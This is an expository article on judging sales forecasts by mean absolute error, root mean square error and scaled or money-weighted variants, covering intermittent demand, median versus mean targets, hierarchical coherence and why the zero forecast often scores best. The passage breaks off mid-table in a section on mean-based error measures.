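# Mean absolute error, root mean square error and money-weighted error in judging sales forecasts

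## Sales series, forecast errors and the two averages

Mean absolute error (MAE) and root mean square error (RMSE) are two common measures of forecast accuracy. MAE is the average size of the misses, whatever their direction. RMSE is the square root of the average squared miss, so one large miss raises it more than several small misses with the same total. In sales forecasting, either score can count misses in units or in money, which gives more weight to expensive products. Companies use these scores to choose between forecasting methods, and the choice can depend on the score used.

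### What a sales forecast is for

A point forecast is a single number, given in advance, for the sales of one product in one period. Retailers need forecasts at several levels. *Forecasting Retail Sales at Every Grain* (Iyer and Dabbeeru, 2026) explains that stores order stock by item and day, while chains plan promotions by item and week in blocks of six to twelve weeks and agree terms with suppliers on volumes over 26 or 52 weeks. A retailer can forecast each level separately, or forecast each product in each store on each day and add up the results. At least in principle, the forecaster has a predictive distribution, which gives a probability to every possible sales figure from zero upwards, and has to decide which single number to take from it as the point forecast.

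When sales are recorded by product, store and day, most of the figures are often zeros. A shop stocks thousands of products but has a limited number of customers each day, few of whom want any given item. Hobor, Brčić and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of Modern Machine Learning Models for Retail Sales Forecasting*, studied 46,841 daily series for hygiene products at a retailer in Southeast Europe. The series averaged 727 days, 492 of them without a sale. Weekly totals have fewer zeros, but *One Global Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) still reports no sales in about 43% of the weeks across 599 store–product series. The online retailer in *SPADE-S* (2025) had over 100 million weekly series, one for each product and geographic area, and more than 90% of them fell into the sparsest class. Forecasters call a series with many zero periods intermittent.

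These series are also skewed, with many small values and a few large ones. Sales cannot fall below zero, but a promotion, a holiday or one customer buying for a canteen can push them far above the usual level. In one of the product groups that Hobor and colleagues examined, the standard deviation of daily sales was 5.42 units and the largest value was 353. A few such values pull the mean of a series above its median, the middle value when the figures are sorted.

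A recorded zero can mean that nobody wanted the product or that it was out of stock. Sales histories understate demand wherever stock ran out, so a forecast that matches recorded sales perfectly may still be too low for ordering.

### Measuring the errors

Suppose a product sells 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 12, 0, 0, 2 and 0 units on ten consecutive days. The mean is 1.5 units a day and the median is 0. A forecaster predicted one unit for every day.

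| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual sales | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 15 |
| Forecast | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Error | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 11 | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 5 |
| Absolute error | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 11 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 19 |
| Squared error | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 121 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 129 |

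The forecast error is actual sales minus forecast sales. With $y_t$ for the sales in period $t$ and $\hat{y}_t$ for the forecast,

$$e_t = y_t - \hat{y}_t .$$

A positive error means the forecast was too low. Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, follow this convention. The textbook chapter *Error measures* instead subtracts actual sales from the forecast, so a reader comparing two reports on bias has to check which sign each uses.

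Bias is the average signed error over the $n$ periods:

$$\text{Bias} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} e_t = \frac{5}{10} = 0.5 .$$

The forecast was half a unit a day too low on average, although it was too high on seven of the ten days. Positive and negative errors cancel in this average, so it does not measure accuracy. *Error measures* gives an example in which sales alternate between 10 and 12 for ten months. A flat forecast of 11 has no bias but misses by one unit every month. A forecast that alternates between 9.5 and 11.5 is biased, because it is always half a unit too low, but it is closer to actual sales every month.

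MAE removes the signs before averaging:

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} |e_t| = \frac{19}{10} = 1.9 .$$

The mean square error (MSE) squares the errors instead, and RMSE takes the root to get back from squared units to units:

$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} e_t^2 = \frac{129}{10} = 12.9, \qquad \text{RMSE} = \sqrt{12.9} \approx 3.59 .$$

RMSE is never smaller than MAE on the same errors, and the two are equal only when all the errors are the same size. Here the day with twelve sales accounts for 11 of the 19 units of absolute error (58%) and 121 of the 129 units of squared error (94%). In expectation, the median of the predictive distribution gives the lowest MAE, and the mean gives the lowest RMSE.

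Neither number shows by itself whether a forecast is good. As *Error measures* points out, an MAE of 15 is excellent for a product that sells about 2,000 units a period and poor for one that sells 30. One remedy is to divide by sales. WAPE, which some authors call WMAPE, is the sum of the absolute errors divided by the sum of actual sales:

$$\text{WAPE} = \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{n} |e_t|}{\sum_{t=1}^{n} y_t} = \frac{19}{15} \approx 1.27, \text{ or } 127\% .$$

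The other remedy is a scaled error, which divides by the typical error of a simple benchmark on the same series. Hyndman and Koehler proposed the mean absolute scaled error (MASE): the MAE of the forecast divided by the MAE that a forecaster would have had in the past by always repeating the last value. RMSSE, the root mean squared scaled error, is the same idea with squares. Let $S$ be the RMSE that repeating the last value would have had on the past sales $y_1, \dots, y_T$. The RMSE of the new forecast is then divided by $S$:

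$$S^2 = \frac{(y_2-y_1)^2 + (y_3-y_2)^2 + \dots + (y_T-y_{T-1})^2}{T-1}, \qquad \text{RMSSE} = \frac{\text{RMSE}}{S} .$$

Suppose sales on the eleven days before the forecast were 2, 0, 0, 0, 4, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 and 2. The benchmark, which repeats each day's figure for the next day, produces ten errors, whose absolute values add up to 12 and whose squares add up to 40. Its past MAE is therefore 1.2 and its past RMSE is 2. The forecast of one unit a day has a MASE of 1.9/1.2 ≈ 1.58 and an RMSSE of 3.59/2 ≈ 1.80.

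A forecast can score above 1 without being worse than the very crude benchmark method, because its task was harder. The benchmark only had to predict one day ahead, while the forecast had to predict up to ten days ahead, and those ten days included a larger sale than any in the history.

For a single series over fixed periods, the divisor is the same for every forecasting method, so WAPE and MASE rank methods exactly as MAE does, and RMSSE ranks them as RMSE does. The divisors can affect the ranking when a company averages scores over many products, because each divisor then changes how much its product's error counts in the average.

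Percentage errors, a familiar alternative, divide each error by that period's sales. Seven of the ten days above had no sales, so this means dividing by zero, and the average percentage error is undefined. Some software leaves out the days without sales. It would score the forecast on only three days, and a forecast of 1,000 units for a day without sales would not affect the score. A "symmetric" version divides by the average of forecast and actual sales instead. *Error measures* shows that on a day without sales this version gives an error of 200% for any forecast above zero, whether 1 or 1,000. WAPE avoids the problem because it divides only once, by total sales.

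### Forecasting methods

The simplest method, the naive forecast, repeats the last value. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022) recommends it as a benchmark because no method can do better on a series that moves purely at random from its last value. A moving average forecasts the mean of the last few periods. Exponential smoothing also averages the past but gives recent periods more weight, and a smoothing constant α between 0 and 1 sets how quickly the weights shrink for older periods.

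Croston's method, from 1972, is the classic technique for intermittent series. It smooths the size of the sales and the interval between them separately, updates both only when a sale occurs, and divides size by interval. In the eleven-day history above, sales averaged 2.67 units and five days apart, so using plain averages instead of smoothed ones would give a forecast of 0.53 units a day. Croston's forecast tends to be too high. The Syntetos–Boylan approximation (SBA) corrects this by multiplying it by 1 − α/2 (Teunter and Duncan, 2006, *Forecasting intermittent demand*). With the α of 0.15 used in that paper, this lowers the forecast by 7.5%. A later variant by Teunter, Syntetos and Babai (TSB) updates the probability of a sale in every period, including periods without a sale, so the forecast falls when a product stops selling.

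Gradient-boosted trees are a machine-learning method that adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors that the earlier trees left. One model can learn from thousands of series along with prices, promotions and the calendar. The usual programs are LightGBM, XGBoost and CatBoost. Pretrained forecasting models are large models that a developer has already trained on many series. A retailer can apply them to its own series with little or no further training. Examples are TimesFM, Chronos-Bolt and Timestral, which the company Mistral released in October 2026.

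### Demand patterns and two datasets

Researchers commonly sort series by two numbers. One is the average inter-demand interval (ADI), the average number of periods from one sale to the next. The other is the squared coefficient of variation of the sale sizes (CV²), the variance of the non-zero sales divided by the square of their mean. The cut-offs are 1.32 for ADI and 0.49 for CV².

| | CV² below 0.49 | CV² above 0.49 |
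|---|---|---|
| ADI below 1.32 | smooth | erratic |
| ADI above 1.32 | intermittent | lumpy |

In the ten-day example, sales occur on days 2, 6 and 9, which gives an ADI of 3.5. Their sizes of 1, 12 and 2 have a mean of 5 and a variance of 24.7, so CV² is 0.99 and the series is lumpy. "Intermittent" excludes lumpy series in this scheme, although the word covers them elsewhere.

The scheme goes back to Syntetos, Boylan and Croston (2005), in *On the categorization of demand patterns*. They compared the theoretical mean square errors of exponential smoothing, Croston's method and a corrected form of it, derived the cut-offs as rules for choosing between these methods, and tested the rules on 3,000 series from the automotive industry. Because the cut-offs depend on squared error, a comparison by absolute error need not give the same ones.

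Two datasets recur in research on such series. The first comes from the M5 competition of 2020, in which thousands of teams forecast Walmart's sales 28 days ahead. *The M5 Accuracy competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) describes the data as daily unit sales of 3,049 products in ten American stores from January 2011 to June 2016. That makes 30,490 product–store series, or 42,840 with the totals for products, departments, stores and states. The organisers scored entries by RMSSE, weighted by dollar sales. *fable.intermittent* (Damato, Zambon and colleagues, 2026) uses a sample of 280 daily series from this dataset. In the sample, 51% of the figures are zeros, the median ADI is 2.06 days and the median CV² is 0.37.

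The second dataset records monthly demand from January 1996 to December 2002 for 5,000 spare parts of Britain's Royal Air Force (RAF), such as valves, diodes, screws and cables. The figures show parts requested, not sold. Damato and colleagues found 90% zeros in this dataset and a median ADI of 10.5 months. Chin, Cheng and Gunawan (2026) applied the four classes in *Accuracy Is Not Service* and found that every part was intermittent or lumpy. In the first four years that Teunter and Duncan analysed, requests averaged 16 pieces and ranged from 1 to 1,330.

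Demand for the RAF parts is thus far sparser than that for the Walmart products. A typical part has demand in only about eight months out of seven years, which leaves little data for fitting a forecasting method and few non-zero outcomes for measuring its errors.

### Two separate choices

The choice of average alone can decide a comparison, and one large sale is enough to make the two averages rank the forecasts differently. If one of the tens in the earlier series, which alternates between 10 and 12, becomes a 20 and both forecasts stay the same, the zigzag forecast still has the lower MAE, at 1.5 against 1.8 for the flat forecast of 11. But the flat forecast has the lower mean square error, at 9 against 11.25.

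Both MAE and RMSE can be computed in pieces or in money. Prices in the RAF data run from 0.3 pence to £4,962. A forecast that falls two pieces short has the same error in pieces for the cheapest part and the most expensive, but in money the errors are 0.6 pence and £9,924. For a single product at a constant price, the choice between MAE and RMSE can change which method scores better, but the unit cannot, because the price multiplies every error equally. The unit starts to matter when prices change or when one score covers several products.

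## The median and the mean: which forecast each measure rewards

MAE and RMSE can rank the same forecasts differently because each is lowest for a different number. Suppose a forecaster thinks that a shop will sell 1, 2, 3 or 12 units of a product next week, with probabilities of 20%, 40%, 20% and 20%. The 12 would be a week with one large order. The median of this predictive distribution is 2 and its mean is 4. Averaging over the four outcomes gives the error to expect from each possible point forecast:

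| Point forecast | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected absolute error | 3.0 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| Expected squared error | 25.4 | 20.4 | 17.4 | 16.4 | 17.4 |

For any predictive distribution of sales, forecasting the median gives the lowest expected absolute error, and forecasting the mean gives the lowest expected squared error.

### Absolute error and the median

*How to fix mean absolute error*, a blog post by the supply-chain software company Blue Yonder, explains the result for the median by moving the forecast one unit at a time. Raising the forecast from 2 to 3 adds one unit of error if sales are 2 or less (a 60% probability) and removes one unit if sales are 3 or more (a 40% probability). The expected error therefore rises by 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Raising the forecast from 1 to 2 adds one unit with a probability of 20% and removes one with a probability of 80%,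 so the expected error falls by 0.6.

In general, let $Y$ be next week's sales, $x$ a whole-number forecast and $F(x)$ the probability that sales will be $x$ or less. Then

$$E|Y-(x+1)| - E|Y-x| = P(Y \le x) - P(Y \ge x+1) = 2F(x) - 1 .$$

The difference is negative while $F(x)$ is below one half, so raising the forecast lowers the expected error, and it is positive once $F(x)$ is above one half. The best forecast is therefore the median, the first $x$ at which $F(x)$ reaches one half. Between two whole numbers the expected error changes in a straight line, so a fractional forecast cannot do better. If $F(x)$ is exactly one half, $x$, $x+1$ and everything between them are equally good. For a quantity that can take any value, the slope of the expected absolute error is $2F(x)-1$, which is zero at the median.

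This calculation depends only on the probabilities on either side of the forecast, not on how far outcomes are from it. If the large order were for 120 units instead of 12, the median would still be 2, but the mean would rise from 4 to 25.6.

### Squared error and the mean

For squared error, write $\mu$ for the mean and split the error into two parts, $Y - x = (Y-\mu) + (\mu - x)$. Squaring produces the squares of both parts and a cross term, $2(\mu-x)(Y-\mu)$. The cross term has an expected value of zero, because $Y$ is on average equal to $\mu$. This leaves

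$$E\left[(Y-x)^2\right] = \operatorname{Var}(Y) + (\mu - x)^2 .$$

The variance does not depend on the forecast, and the second term is zero only when $x = \mu$. In the example the variance is 16.4. A forecast of 2 adds (4 − 2)² = 4 to it, which gives the 20.4 in the table.

With squared error, changing the forecast has a larger effect on the error for weeks whose sales are far from it. When the forecast rises from 2 to 3, the squared error for a week with 12 sales falls from 100 to 81, while for a week with one sale it rises only from 1 to 4. The unlikely large order therefore raises the best forecast to 4, even though the shop will never sell exactly 4 in a week.

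Taking the square root doesn't change how methods rank, because the root of a larger number is always larger. The method with the lower MSE also has the lower RMSE, and the mean remains the best forecast. This applies when the root is taken once, after averaging all the squared errors. A company that takes a root for each product and then averages the roots can get a different ranking.

A forecast equal to the mean has an expected bias of zero. In the example, a forecast equal to the median is on average two units a week too low. *Error measures* aims for unbiased forecasts, so it recommends squared error over MAE for products with low sales. Blue Yonder defends MAE as a first choice because the cost of a miss is often proportional to its size. If customers want 9 baskets of strawberries, a shop that stocks 8 loses one sale, and a shop that stocks 11 throws two baskets away. If a missing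 basket costs as much as a surplus one, the median is the right number to stock. The two recommendations differ because they assume different uses for the forecast.

### How skew separates the two targets

In *Why the “best” point forecast depends on the error or accuracy measure*, a commentary on the M4 forecasting competition, Kolassa (2020) concludes that no single point forecast can be best under several measures when the measures have different targets. A forecaster who submits one number to be scored by both MAE and RMSE must accept a worse score than was achievable on at least one of them.

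How much depends on the skew. Kolassa (2022), in *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?*, uses a gamma distribution with shape 2 and scale 1. Its curve starts at zero, peaks at 1 and has a long tail to the right. The mean is 2. The median $m$ is the solution of

$$(1+m)\,e^{-m} = \tfrac{1}{2},$$

which is about 1.678, or 16% below the mean. The forecast with the lowest expected percentage error is lower still, at 0.693.

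With this moderate skew, forecasting the wrong target raises the expected error by only about 3%. The expected absolute error is 1.052 for a forecast of the median (1.678) and 1.083 for a forecast of the mean (2). The expected RMSE is 1.414 for the mean and 1.450 for the median. A 3% difference is still enough to reverse the order of two methods that are otherwise about equally good. In the example with the large order, where the skew is greater, forecasting the mean gives an expected absolute error one third higher than forecasting the median.

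The two targets coincide when the predictive distribution is symmetric, because the mean and the median are then both at its centre. Even when it is skewed, they can coincide by chance. The Poisson distribution, a common model for the number of independent purchases in a period, is skewed, but with a mean of 4 it also has a median of 4. Blue Yonder considers this distribution a good fit for retail sales and notes that its mean and median are usually close. The gap matters more for slow sellers. A Poisson distribution with a mean of 9.6 has a median of 9, which is 6% lower, while one with a mean of 2.6 has a median of 2, which is 23% lower. Large orders and promotions widen the gap by producing more skew than the Poisson distribution allows for.

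### Matching the score to the question

In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009, published in a statistics journal in 2011), Gneiting turned these facts into a rule for judging forecasters. Gneiting uses the term "scoring function" for any formula that converts a forecast and an outcome into a penalty, such as absolute error or squared error. Evaluators usually asked for "a forecast" without saying whether they meant the mean, the median or something else, and then applied one or more scoring functions. Academics and companies tended to use different ones. Of 32 forecasting papers in the 2008 volume of the *International Journal of Forecasting*, 21 used squared error and 10 used absolute error. In a 2007 survey of organisations, 9% used squared error and 36% used absolute error.

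A simulation by Gneiting shows how this practice can mislead. He generated 100,000 daily values of a volatile asset. Each was the square of a random draw from a normal distribution whose variance changed from day to day, so most values were small and a few were very large. The long-run average was 1. Three forecasters predicted each value one day ahead. The statistician knew how the values were generated, including the current variance, and forecast each day's true mean. The optimist always forecast 5, and the pessimist always forecast 0.05.

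| Forecaster | Mean square error | MAE |
|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 |

The pessimist has a slightly lower MAE than the statistician, although the pessimist knows nothing about the current day and always forecasts one-twentieth of the long-run average. The statistician forecasts the mean, but expected MAE is lowest for a forecast of the median, which in this simulation is only 0.455 times the mean. When Gneiting had a forecaster with the statistician's knowledge give the median instead, the MAE fell to 0.86, well below the pessimist's.

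Gneiting concludes that whoever requests a forecast must do one of two things in advance: announce the scoring function, or name the quantity wanted and later use a scoring function that is consistent for it. A scoring function $S$ is consistent for the mean if no forecast has a lower expected penalty than the mean, whatever the predictive distribution:

$$E\,S(\mu, Y) \le E\,S(x, Y) \quad \text{for every forecast } x .$$

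The definition for the median is the same, with the median in place of $\mu$. Many scoring functions are consistent for the mean, but squared error and its multiples are the only ones that depend solely on the forecast error.

The announcement has to come first because a forecaster can choose the right number from the predictive distribution only when the target is known. Gneiting says organisers of forecasting competitions should also tell participants the score in advance and, if they use scores with different targets, accept a separate forecast for each. The US Census Bureau planned to judge its population estimates by five measures, including RMSE and the mean absolute percentage error. Gneiting called it impossible to design estimates that minimise both. Gneiting accepts the use of several measures if all are consistent for the same target.

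Patton (2014), in *Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts*, argues that forecasters need to know the exact score as well as the target. All scores that are consistent for the mean rank two forecasters the same way if their models are correct, the coefficients are known exactly, and one forecaster has all the information that the other has. These conditions rarely hold in practice. In one of Patton's simulations, one forecaster repeated the last value of a slowly changing series, while the other used the correct type of model but estimated its coefficients from 100 past values. Repeating the last value won by squared error, but the estimated model won under some other scores that are also consistent for the mean.

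Patton's point also applies when sales are symmetric around their mean. MAE and RMSE then have the same target, but they can still rank two imperfect methods differently. Suppose one method misses by 3 units every week, above and below equally often. Another is exactly right in three weeks out of four and misses by 10 units in the fourth, also above and below equally often. The second method has the lower MAE, at 2.5 against 3, but the higher mean square error, at 25 against 9. A company comparing methods therefore has to decide how much a large miss matters, even if its sales are not skewed.

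### Evaluation and estimation

The Modern Forecasting blog post *Are you sure you’re precise?* argues that choosing the best method by some measure imposes the properties of that measure on the forecasts. Some forecasters instead regard evaluation as separate from fitting. They accept that the mean and the median matter when a program fits a model to past sales, but argue that any reasonable measure can show how accurate the finished model is.

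Suppose a company tests twenty methods on the product with the occasional large order, and none of the developers used absolute error to fit their model. Some methods forecast about 2 units a week, others about 4. If the company keeps the method with the lowest MAE, it will most likely keep one that forecasts about 2, which is the median, even though nobody decided to forecast the median. Over 50 weeks, the forecasts will add up to about 100 units and the sales to about 200.

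The purpose of the forecast should determine the measure, so Modern Forecasting also rejects the opposite rule, that a model fitted with squared errors must be evaluated with them. A company that needs medians can reasonably compare all its methods by MAE, including those fitted with squared errors, and keep the one with the lowest MAE.

Such a comparison shows which output is most useful as it stands, but not necessarily which method predicts sales best. If only one developer fitted a model by minimising absolute error, MAE favours that model on skewed series, even if its estimate of the distribution of future sales is no better than the others'. If the methods produce whole predictive distributions, the evaluator can avoid this problem by taking the median of each distribution to compute MAE and the mean to compute RMSE. In Blue Yonder's example, a Poisson forecast has a mean of 7.3 and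 a median of 7. If 9 units sell, the evaluator should record an absolute error of 2, measured from the median, rather than 1.7, measured from the mean.

### Adding up forecasts across products and stores

The choice of target also affects whether forecasts add up. The mean of a total is always the sum of the separate means:

$$E[X+Y] = E[X] + E[Y],$$

whether or not the sales of the two products or stores are related. Medians generally do not have this property. Take four shops, each with the distribution from the start of this section and independent of the others. The medians add up to 8 units. But the chance that at least one of the four shops gets a large order is 1 − 0.8⁴ = 59%, and in that case the total is at least 15. The median of the total is therefore at least 15, close to the mean of 16. A large order is unlikely in any one shop but likely somewhere in the group.

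Kolassa works out the less extreme case of two stores whose sales both follow the gamma distribution with mean 2 and median 1.678:

| Target | Sum of the two store forecasts | Total, stores independent | Total, correlation 0.78 | Total, correlation −0.66 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Median | 3.356 | 3.672 | 3.420 | 3.828 |

If the stores' sales are independent, the median of total sales is 9% higher than the sum of the stores' medians. A positive correlation narrows the gap, because good and bad weeks then tend to coincide and the total is nearly as skewed as each store's sales. A negative correlation widens it.

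More stores make the problem worse. For 100 independent stores of this kind, the medians add up to 167.8, but the median of total sales is 199.7, because high sales in some stores offset low sales in others and make the distribution of the total almost symmetric. A chain that planned its purchases by adding up the store medians would order 16% too little. Blue Yonder makes a similar point about rounding. Poisson distributions with means of 1.7 and 2.6 both have a median of 2, so the same stock is right for a single day, but over 100 days the shop would need about 170 units in one case and 260 in the other.

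Retailers usually want coherent forecasts, in which the forecasts for products and stores add up to those for regions and the whole chain. Kolassa argues that MAE, WAPE and MASE are unsuitable for judging coherent forecasts unless the predictive distributions are symmetric. The forecasts with the lowest expected absolute error at each level are medians, which generally do not add up. Kolassa points out that few people would expect other quantiles to add up. For example, the sales figure that a chain will stay below with 95% probability is almost always smaller than the sum of the corresponding figures for its stores. RMSE avoids the conflict because its best forecasts are means, which do add up.

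The commentary was a reply to *On the evaluation of hierarchical forecasts* (Athanasopoulos and Kourentzes, 2023), a practical guide to evaluating forecasts at several levels. The guide covers differences in scale, intermittent series, the forecast horizon and the different decisions that one set of forecasts may serve. According to Kolassa, one of its recommendations allows absolute measures such as MAE, WAPE and MASE for coherent forecasts, but not the mean absolute percentage error.

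To test both positions on the two independent gamma stores, suppose the company chooses the coherent forecasts that minimize the sum of the expected absolute errors for the two stores and for their total. These forecasts are about 1.77 for each store and 3.54 for the total. They are neither means nor medians, but at each level the expected absolute error is only about 0.2% higher than that of the best separate forecast. For mildly skewed series like these, the advice of Athanasopoulos and Kourentzes does little harm.

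With 100 stores the conflict is greater. The best forecast is 1.68 units per store if the company scores only the store forecasts by MAE, but 2.00 if it scores only the total. Any score that combines the two levels requires a compromise that depends on their weights, so changing the weights can change which method wins, even if nobody's view of future sales has changed. With squared errors the best forecast is 2.00 per store whatever the weights. Kolassa's advice is therefore safer for skewed series such as the daily sales of single products in single stores.

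RMSE and MAE often favour the same method in practice. Sprangers and Wadman (2023) used a large online retailer's forecasting system to test a way of training models on several levels of a product hierarchy at once. The method improved accuracy across the hierarchy by about 5–10% on both measures. When one method is better by that much on both, a company can choose it without settling whether to forecast the median or the mean. If the measures disagree, a company that needs its forecasts to add up has good reason to follow RMSE.

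A company can also stop requiring point forecasts to add up. Kolassa suggests putting more effort into predicting the joint distribution of all the series, which includes how the sales of different products and stores move together. From the same prediction, a planner could then take a median for one store's shelf and a mean for the chain's purchasing budget. Methods for scoring such joint predictions were at an early stage when Kolassa wrote.

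## Series with many zeros: when predicting no sales scores best

Suppose a shop sells half a unit of a product a day on average, and daily sales follow a Poisson distribution. The shop then sells nothing on 61% of days, one unit on 30% and two or more on 9%. The median is zero, so the zero forecast, which predicts no sales in every period, has the lowest expected MAE.

| Daily forecast | MAE | RMSE | Bias |
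|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the median) | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 (the mean) | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0 |

The zero forecast's error on any day is the number of units sold, so its MAE equals average sales. The forecast of 0.5 is off by half a unit on the 91% of days with no sale or one sale, and by at least 1.5 units on the others. Its MAE is 21% higher than the zero forecast's, although it predicts the right total of about 50 units over 100 days and the zero forecast predicts none.

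### How many zeros it takes

If a product's daily sales follow a Poisson distribution with mean $\mu$, the probability of no sales in a day is $e^{-\mu}$. This probability is above one half when $\mu$ is below $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$, so a forecast of zero has the lowest expected MAE for any product that sells fewer than about 4.85 units a week. *Assessing predictive count data distributions* (Kolassa, 2016), a talk on forecasting small sales figures, uses means of 0.05, 0.3 and 0.6 as examples. The best forecast by MAE is zero for all three, although the last product sells twelve times as fast as the first.

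For any other distribution, forecasting zero gives the lowest expected MAE if the probability of no sales is more than one half, because the median is then zero. The best forecast by MAE is therefore zero for a product that sells 1,000 units on four days out of ten, just as it is for one that sells a single unit on those days.

The problem is common in practice. The forecasting-software company Lokad compared methods on dozens of retail stores and found that the zero forecast usually had the lowest MAE, by a comfortable margin. Doszyń (2020), in *Biasedness of Forecasts Errors for Intermittent Demand Data*, tested four methods on ten products from a company that sells tools and work clothes. Each product sold in 12% to 41% of weeks. The zero forecast had the lowest MAE for all ten, and its average MASE was 0.61, compared with 0.91 to 0.93 for the historical average, Croston's method and TSB.

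A method can still beat the zero forecast on MAE if it can identify the periods when sales are likely, because the rule applies separately to each period's predictive distribution. Suppose a product sells one unit on 80% of Saturdays and nothing on other days. About 89% of its daily figures are zeros, but a forecast of one unit for Saturdays and zero for other days has an MAE of 0.03, against 0.11 for the zero forecast. Without such a pattern, a program that fits a model by minimising absolute error will learn to predict zero. This gives it an unfair advantage in comparisons by MAE, of the kind that Hewamalage and colleagues criticise in machine-learning papers.

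### When the zero forecast also wins on RMSE

In expectation, no forecast has a lower RMSE than the true mean. But a forecaster has to estimate the mean from past sales, and a poor estimate can do worse than zero. Let $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ be the mean and variance of sales, and let $\hat{x}$ be a forecast computed from the past. If sales in different periods are independent, then

$$\text{MSE of zero} = \sigma^2 + \mu^2, \qquad \text{MSE of } \hat{x} = \sigma^2 + E\left[(\hat{x}-\mu)^2\right].$$

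Variance adds the same amount to the expected squared error of the forecast $\hat{x}$ and of the zero forecast, so the zero forecast scores better when the expected squared estimation error, $E[(\hat{x}-\mu)^2]$, is larger than the squared mean, $\mu^2$. A slow-selling product has a small mean, so a modest estimation error is enough to make the zero forecast score better.

A product that sells one unit with probability 0.1 in each period, and otherwise nothing, has mean sales of 0.1 and a variance $\sigma^2$ of 0.09. Exponential smoothing gives past sales the weights $\alpha$, $\alpha(1-\alpha)$, $\alpha(1-\alpha)^2$ and so on. The squares of these weights add up to $\alpha/(2-\alpha)$, so after a long history the expected squared estimation error is $\sigma^2\alpha/(2-\alpha)$.

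| Forecast | Squared estimation error | MSE | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| True mean, 0.1 | 0 | 0.0900 | 0.300 |
| Exponential smoothing, α = 0.1 | 0.0047 | 0.0947 | 0.308 |
| Exponential smoothing, α = 0.2 | 0.0100 | 0.1000 | 0.316 |
| Exponential smoothing, α = 0.3 | 0.0159 | 0.1059 | 0.325 |
| Zero | 0.0100 | 0.1000 | 0.316 |

Exponential smoothing beats the zero forecast with a smoothing constant of 0.1, ties with it at 0.2 and loses to it at 0.3. A higher constant bases the forecast on fewer periods, so it jumps after each sale and stays too high for several periods.

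If the size of the sales also varies, the zero forecast wins when

$$\alpha > \frac{2p}{1+\text{CV}^2},$$

where $p$ is the probability of a sale and CV² measures the variation in sale sizes, as in the classification of demand patterns. Rare sales and uneven sizes both lower the limit.

One of Doszyń's products shows the same effect in real data. Over the five test weeks it sold an average of 0.20 units a week, while TSB forecast about 0.46. TSB's squared estimation error was about 0.07, more than the squared mean of 0.04, so the zero forecast had the lower MSE, at 0.20 against 0.23. Across all ten products, however, the zero forecast had the worst RMSSE, at 0.66 against 0.58 to 0.60 for the other methods. Doszyń concludes that companies should use squared errors for such series. But the test gave the historical average an advantage, because every product's average sales in the test weeks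 exactly matched its past average, so this method had no estimation error.

Changes in demand increase the estimation error. When a product stops selling, the zero forecast becomes exactly right, but Croston's forecast stays at its old level.

### The air-force spare parts

Teunter and Duncan included the zero forecast in their study of 5,000 RAF parts as a benchmark they expected to come last. They compared it with a 12-month moving average, exponential smoothing, Croston's method and two of its variants. The zero forecast had the lowest RMSE and the lowest MAE, with an MAE of 1.58 pieces a month against 2.90 for the next best method. Varying the smoothing constant between 0.1 and 0.2 made little difference.

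They explain the result with a part that has no demand in nine months out of ten and demand for 10 pieces in the other month. Forecasting zero every month gives an MAE of 1, while forecasting the true mean of one piece a month gives an MAE of 1.8. They add that the same argument holds to a lesser extent for RMSE, but it does not hold in their own example, where the true mean has an RMSE of 3.00 and the zero forecast has an RMSE of 3.16.

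Estimation error is a better explanation for the RMSE result. The parts had demand in about one month per year, so $p$ is about 1/12. With the smoothing constant of 0.15 that Teunter and Duncan used, the formula above predicts that exponential smoothing will have a higher RMSE than the zero forecast if CV² exceeds 0.11. A similar calculation for the 12-month moving average gives a limit of 0.08. Teunter and Duncan say that request sizes varied considerably, so many parts are probably above both limits.

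The problem with Croston's method was that it updates only when someone requests the part, so its starting values still have a weight of 0.85⁴ = 52% after four requests. For a part with no demand in its first year, those values were only an assumption of one piece every 12 months.

Teunter and Duncan conclude that errors per period are the wrong way to judge forecasts of intermittent demand. The zero forecast came last when they compared how reliably each method kept parts in stock. Their conclusion is stronger for MAE than for RMSE, because a forecast of zero would score better on MAE than even a forecast of the true mean. The RMSE result is still useful, because it suggests that none of the methods estimated mean demand well enough to beat zero.

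### Scoring forecasts against the underlying mean

Prestwich, Rossi and colleagues (2014), in *Mean-based error measures for intermittent demand forecasting*, proposed a different remedy. They replace actual sales in the error with the mean of the process that generates them:

$$e_t^{m} = \mu_t - \hat{y}_t .$$

The average absolute or squared value of these errors is lowest when the forecast is the mean. In the Poisson example at the start of this section, the mean-based MAE is 0 for a forecast of 0.5 and 0.5 for a forecast of zero.

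They tested the idea on simulated sales, where they could calculate the mean. In the first four patterns below, sales occur independently with a fixed probability. Sales are almost always one unit in some of these patterns and vary in size in the others, averaging about 3.9 units. In the fifth, sales of one unit come in streaks, with a 70% probability of a sale after a period with one and 30% after a period without. Each simulation ran for 100,000 periods. They compared SBA, exponential smoothing and the zero forecast, and each score used the best of the smoothing constants 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3.

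| Pattern | MAE: SBA | MAE: smoothing | MAE: zero | MSE: SBA | MSE: smoothing | MSE: zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability 0.2, one unit | 0.318 | 0.321 | 0.201 | 0.163 | 0.169 | 0.202 |
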